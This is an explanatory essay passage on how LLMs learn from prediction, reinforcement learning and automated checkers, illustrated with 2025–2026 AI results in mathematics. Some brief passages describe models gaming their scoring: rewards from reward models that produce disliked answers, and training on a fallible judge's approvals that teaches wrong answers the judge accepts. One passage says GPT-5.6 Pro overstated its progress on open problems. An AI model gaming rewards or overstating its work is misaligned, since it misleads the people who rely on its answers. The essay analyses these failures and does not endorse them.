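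*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., November 2025) reported that GPT-4.1-mini solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was given the strategy and made one move at a time, with other runs of the model voting on each move. It was therefore reliable enough at single steps, though this doesn't show that it could have managed the whole solution alone. Later models have also produced new proofs in research mathematics, which is a much better test of long reasoning than moving discs. The collapse was real for early 2025 models under those conditions, but it wasn't a general limit on what models trained to predict text can work out.

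### Reading a failure

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Communications of the ACM that people have called this mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jagged intelligence". The mixture makes both successes and failures easy to misread. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and recommends borrowing some from research on babies and animals. One warning from that research is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse could answer only when it saw someone who knew the answer, and that it stopped tapping when that person unconsciously moved.

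Pfungst changed the cue and left the sum the same, and the best experiments on language models do likewise. An irrelevant clause doesn't change the number of kiwis, and an unlikely message is as easy to decipher by the rule as a likely one. When accuracy falls in such a test, a surface cue was influencing the answers. Accuracy would have to fall to the level of guessing to show that the model, like Hans, had only the cue. It didn't fall that far for o1-preview on the ciphers or for OLMo-2 on the pairs, and o4-mini's accuracy did not collapse at all when the problems contained irrelevant sentences.

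A model's not knowing a birthday isn't evidence for or against understanding. A person who had never come across the date couldn't work it out by understanding the question, though most people would admit they didn't know.

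## What do feedback and checking add to prediction?

Pretraining compares a model's predictions with text that people have written. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This can select directly for qualities such as correct arithmetic or working code, which pretraining favors only to the extent that writers tend to produce them.

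### Scoring whole answers

Suppose someone asks what 12 pens cost at three for £2, and a model has only three possible answers. The table treats each answer as a single choice with its own score, as if it were one token. The third column shows how the scores move if a training text contains the first answer. For the last column, the model writes the answers itself and earns 1 point for a right one and 0 for a wrong one. It earns 0.3 points on average, and each score moves on average by p × (points − 0.3), where p is the answer's probability:

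| Answer | Probability | Change after training on a text | Average change after scoring answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four lots of £2, so £8" | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.14 |
| "£8" | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.07 |
| "12 × £2, so £24" | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.21 |

Training on the text lowers the model's score for "£8", even though that answer is correct, because the writer worded it differently. Training that awards points for correct answers raises the scores of both "£8" and the writer's wording. But if the model never wrote a correct answer, every answer would earn 0 points, the same as the average, and no score would change.

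Real answers have many tokens, and the simplest methods make all of them more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. A sensible step therefore becomes less likely when it appears in a wrong answer. Over many answers, sensible steps mostly still become more likely, because they occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

Writing whole answers also lets a model practice continuing from its own mistakes, which it rarely does in pretraining. A phrase such as "that can't be right" becomes more probable if the answers containing it tend to reach good conclusions.

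### Where the scores come from

For a letter or a summary, the scores usually come from human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 88%. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read. Developers often add a penalty for moving the language model too far from its earlier distribution, because training on the score alone tends to produce answers that score highly but that people dislike.

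Other tasks have results that a program can check. It can compare a number with an answer key, run code on test cases, or pass a proof to a proof checker such as Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a fluent proof with a gap in it gets no reward.

### Room to drop a bad line

Reasoning models, which developers train largely on checkable results, can use their written working to try an approach and abandon it.

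Suppose each approach a model tries has a 20% chance of being right. If the model accepted every right approach, rejected nine out of ten wrong ones, and tried again after each rejection, each try would have a 20% chance of ending with a right approach and an 8% chance (a tenth of 80%) of ending with a wrong one. It would then end with a right approach in 20 cases out of 28, or 71%, compared with 20% if it always kept its first. If it accepted and rejected approaches at random, it would still be right only 20% of the time, however long it wrote.

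### Does feedback teach anything new?

Stephanie Chan argues in *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* that this kind of training has made the old description of language models as pattern matchers outdated. Chan's example is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, for which reinforcement learning took half of the training computation. Chan argues that such models learn to reach goals, and that they try out sequences of actions that were not in the pretraining data.

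A model trained with feedback has also learned from its own text and how well that text scored, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks it has learned only the statistics of other people's text. But even when this training uses half of the computation, it may not account for half of the learning. Much of the computation goes into writing the answers, and a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. If the model is right 1% of the time, the score carries only about 0.08 bits on average.

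Feedback may therefore mostly make models more reliable at what they could already do after pretraining. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models mathematics and programming problems before and after training on checkable results. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did as well or better with a large number of attempts. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so training that raises the 1% to 60% may not let the model solve any new problems.

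*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, reports a different result. They trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of problems, and it solved some that its base model had failed on every attempt. How far feedback goes beyond sharpening probably depends on the amount of feedback and the tasks it covers.

The dispute also depends on what it means for an answer to be in the base model already. Softmax never rules a token out completely, so even a network with random weights would eventually write every proof there is. The important difference is how long that would take. Suppose a proof needs ten good choices in a row, and a base model makes each with a probability of 10%. It will succeed about once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 80%, it will succeed about once in nine. "Sharpening" is a fair name for this, but it makes it practical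 to find a proof that nobody would otherwise have seen.

### A checker needs something to check

If a program can recognize a correct proof, one might think that the checker does the real work and the model only has to supply guesses. The arithmetic of search rules this out. With 1,000 options at each of 10 steps, there are

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰

possible paths. If only one of them works, a checker that tests a billion paths per second will need up to 30 trillion years, over 2,000 times the age of the universe. Even if a million different paths work, a random proposer will need about 10²⁴ attempts on average. A model that narrows each step to three options including the right one leaves only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths, which the same checker can test in a fraction of a second.

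Checking each step separately also helps enormously, since ten steps with 1,000 options each need at most 10,000 tests. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how the mathematician Ernest Ryu did something like this in 2025. He asked ChatGPT whether a widely used method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles down, a question from 1983. ChatGPT's proofs kept failing, but they often contained correct steps before the error. Ryu kept those steps, fed them back, and after about 12 hours had a proof for a simplified version. The full result followed a few days later.

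Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve automates the process for problems whose solutions can be scored numerically. A language model writes programs, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones and varies them. Quanta Magazine reports that on 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36.

### Erdős's grid

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

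Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, because each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair has two ends. Shrinking the grid until the distance 5 becomes 1 gives about 6n pairs, because that distance occurs in 12 directions, either 5 squares straight or 3 squares one way and 4 the other. Erdős used distances that occur in more and more directions as the grid grows, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with the number of pairs growing more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. The model disproved this by showing that for some fixed δ above zero there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

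The model treated the points of the grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and replaced these with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, discuss the proof in Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one of these number systems and take larger and larger numbers in it. Sawin explains that this gives essentially Erdős's original result whichever system one chooses, so there is no sign that changing the system helps. The model instead limited the size of the numbers and moved through an endless series of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of this approach, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often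 fails.

Thomas Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the proof: time, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in generalizing the grid, and enough number theory to complete the proof. The model's written reasoning shows some of this. Arul Shankar reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. The model went through a vast range of ideas quickly, and once it reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof quite methodically.

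OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and this was the one it announced. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had described the AI results of early 2026 to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The success shows what such a model can do, but gives little evidence of how often it can do it. But the best of a few hundred or even a few million random texts would still not be a proof in number theory.

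### A map that cannot be reversed

The search was harder still for the Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to the nineteenth century. It concerns maps that move each point of a space to another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how the map stretches the space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes the space near a point. The conjecture was that another map of the same kind can always undo such a map.

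In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions that disproves this. It moves (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, since an inverse would have to send one point to three places. Checking this takes only school algebra. For the second point, for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with a proof checker on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

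Finding the map is harder than checking it. Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a general polynomial of this degree has 120 coefficients, while about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero. He considers such a map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map consists of three polynomials, so if each coefficient could take only ten values, there would be 10³⁶⁰ maps to try.

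A hidden structure makes the coincidence less surprising. Tao builds the map by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different factors can arise in three ways, depending on which factor was the linear expression, so three points land in the same place. With a suitable restriction on the pairs of expressions, a small change to a pair always changes the cubic, and this satisfies all 1,300 equations at once. It is still surprising that three ordinary coordinates are enough to describe the restricted pairs.

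Tao worked this out afterwards, so Fable may have got there another way. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, also shows in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how one could find such a map with very elementary mathematics. The ingredients had been available all along, but people had lacked a reason to combine them in this way.

### Only counterexamples?

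In August 2026 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers noted that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved by then had been solved with examples or counterexamples rather than proofs. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) gives the obvious explanation that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, which suits a machine that can search for one.

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, doubts that this explanation is complete, because people who prove theorems also have to find things, such as the right intermediate statement. His own explanation is that models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and make many failed attempts. They therefore do best on problems that can be solved by trying many fairly ordinary ideas until one works. People have an advantage when there are too many possibilities to try and someone has to sense which are worth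 following, an ability Gowers calls a "nose". He suggests that models have little opportunity to learn this from text because published proofs leave out the dead ends. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it repeatedly presented its work as reducing the question to a narrower one, but got no closer to an answer.

Gowers expected his account to become outdated quickly, and the part about counterexamples did. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

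Three days after that post, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This statement compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A standard shortcut gives the determinant in roughly 20³, or 8,000, operations. The best known method for the permanent needs around 2²⁰, or a million, operations, and the number doubles with each extra row.

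The proofs show that the permanent has no shortcut like the determinant's. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed for a matrix with n rows must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n but stay far below 2ⁿ. Because the result covers every possible method of calculation, no single counterexample could have established it.

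### When the combination is the discovery

The writer Dan Davies accepts that such results are impressive but thinks the explanation is less exciting. His example in *it's in the literature* is Thomas Royen, a retired statistician who realized he could prove the Gaussian correlation inequality with standard formulas from his field. Other mathematicians had expected the proof to need difficult geometry, and few of them knew the formulas. Davies suggests that language models do the same thing on a much larger scale, by connecting parts of the literature whose readers have little contact with each other.

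Much of the evidence on the unit distance problem supports this. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Gowers proposes to measure a proof's difficulty by how many bits of hints an expert would need to find it. "Look for a counterexample" is about one bit, or somewhat more if nobody expects one. Gowers guesses that the hints for the unit distance proof would be fairly short. For comparison, specifying one of 1,000 options takes about ten bits, so specifying ten such choices takes about 100.

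Other results fit Davies's account less well. In Gowers (2026), *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the MIT student Isaac Rajagopal describes how the model improved one of his theorems. Rajagopal had built sets of whole numbers from fast-growing sequences such as 1, 4, 16 and 64. The model found sets of much smaller numbers whose sums behave similarly. Rajagopal did not know whether such sets existed, and he calls the key idea "completely original" as far as he can tell. But some of its ingredients date from 1938 and 1963. A Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), says the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur judged that the advance on VP ≠ VNP went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques.

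The objection that a model "only recombines what was there" leaves out the hard part of finding a proof, which is choosing what to combine. Every proof in Lean, including any human proof translated into it, consists of permitted steps from known starting points. Suppose a proof needs three particular results out of 10,000 known ones. There are 167 billion ways to choose three, and nearly all of them prove nothing of interest. Royen's discovery was the right choice of formulas, and nobody thinks less of it because the formulas were already known. Davies draws the same conclusion about prediction, writing that these results refute the idea that "it's just next token prediction" is an important thing to say.

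The word is still partly justified as a claim about kinds of originality. Combining existing tools differs from inventing a concept that opens a new field, and Davies isn't convinced that models can do the second. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be a step towards inventing such a concept. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for years, found that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information. But hardly anyone had understood the proof when Aaronson wrote, so it was too early to tell whether the code would be useful elsewhere.

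### Where nobody can check the answer

Moshkovitz also complained that much of the same paper was unclear or didn't make sense, and that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Lean had accepted the proof, so its logic was coherent, but proof checkers don't test whether a reader can see why the author took each step.

A fallible judge's approval is also least reliable on hard problems, where a model most needs it. Suppose a judge approves every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, 95% of the approved answers will be right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, just 17% of them will be. Training on those approvals would mainly teach the model to write wrong answers that the judge approves. Mathematicians face this problem too when a proof has no formal version. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* mentions a claimed AI disproof of another conjecture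 that apparently failed because it used, without stating it, a kind of group that the conjecture excludes.

Feedback still helps with writing, as the better lines of poetry from post-trained models showed. But people's preferences are a less reliable guide than a proof checker. The "nose" that Gowers describes is hard to score at all, since a promising direction may take months to produce results. Gowers suggests penalizing a model during training for exploring too many dead ends, which is possible in mathematics because the training program can at least check whether the model has reached a solution.

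Davies doubts that the success in mathematics will carry over well to other sciences, and expects less success in the humanities and none in his own subject, general management. A program can test a million candidate proofs in a day, but a company that follows a model's advice about a merger gets one result, years later, and never finds out what would have happened otherwise.
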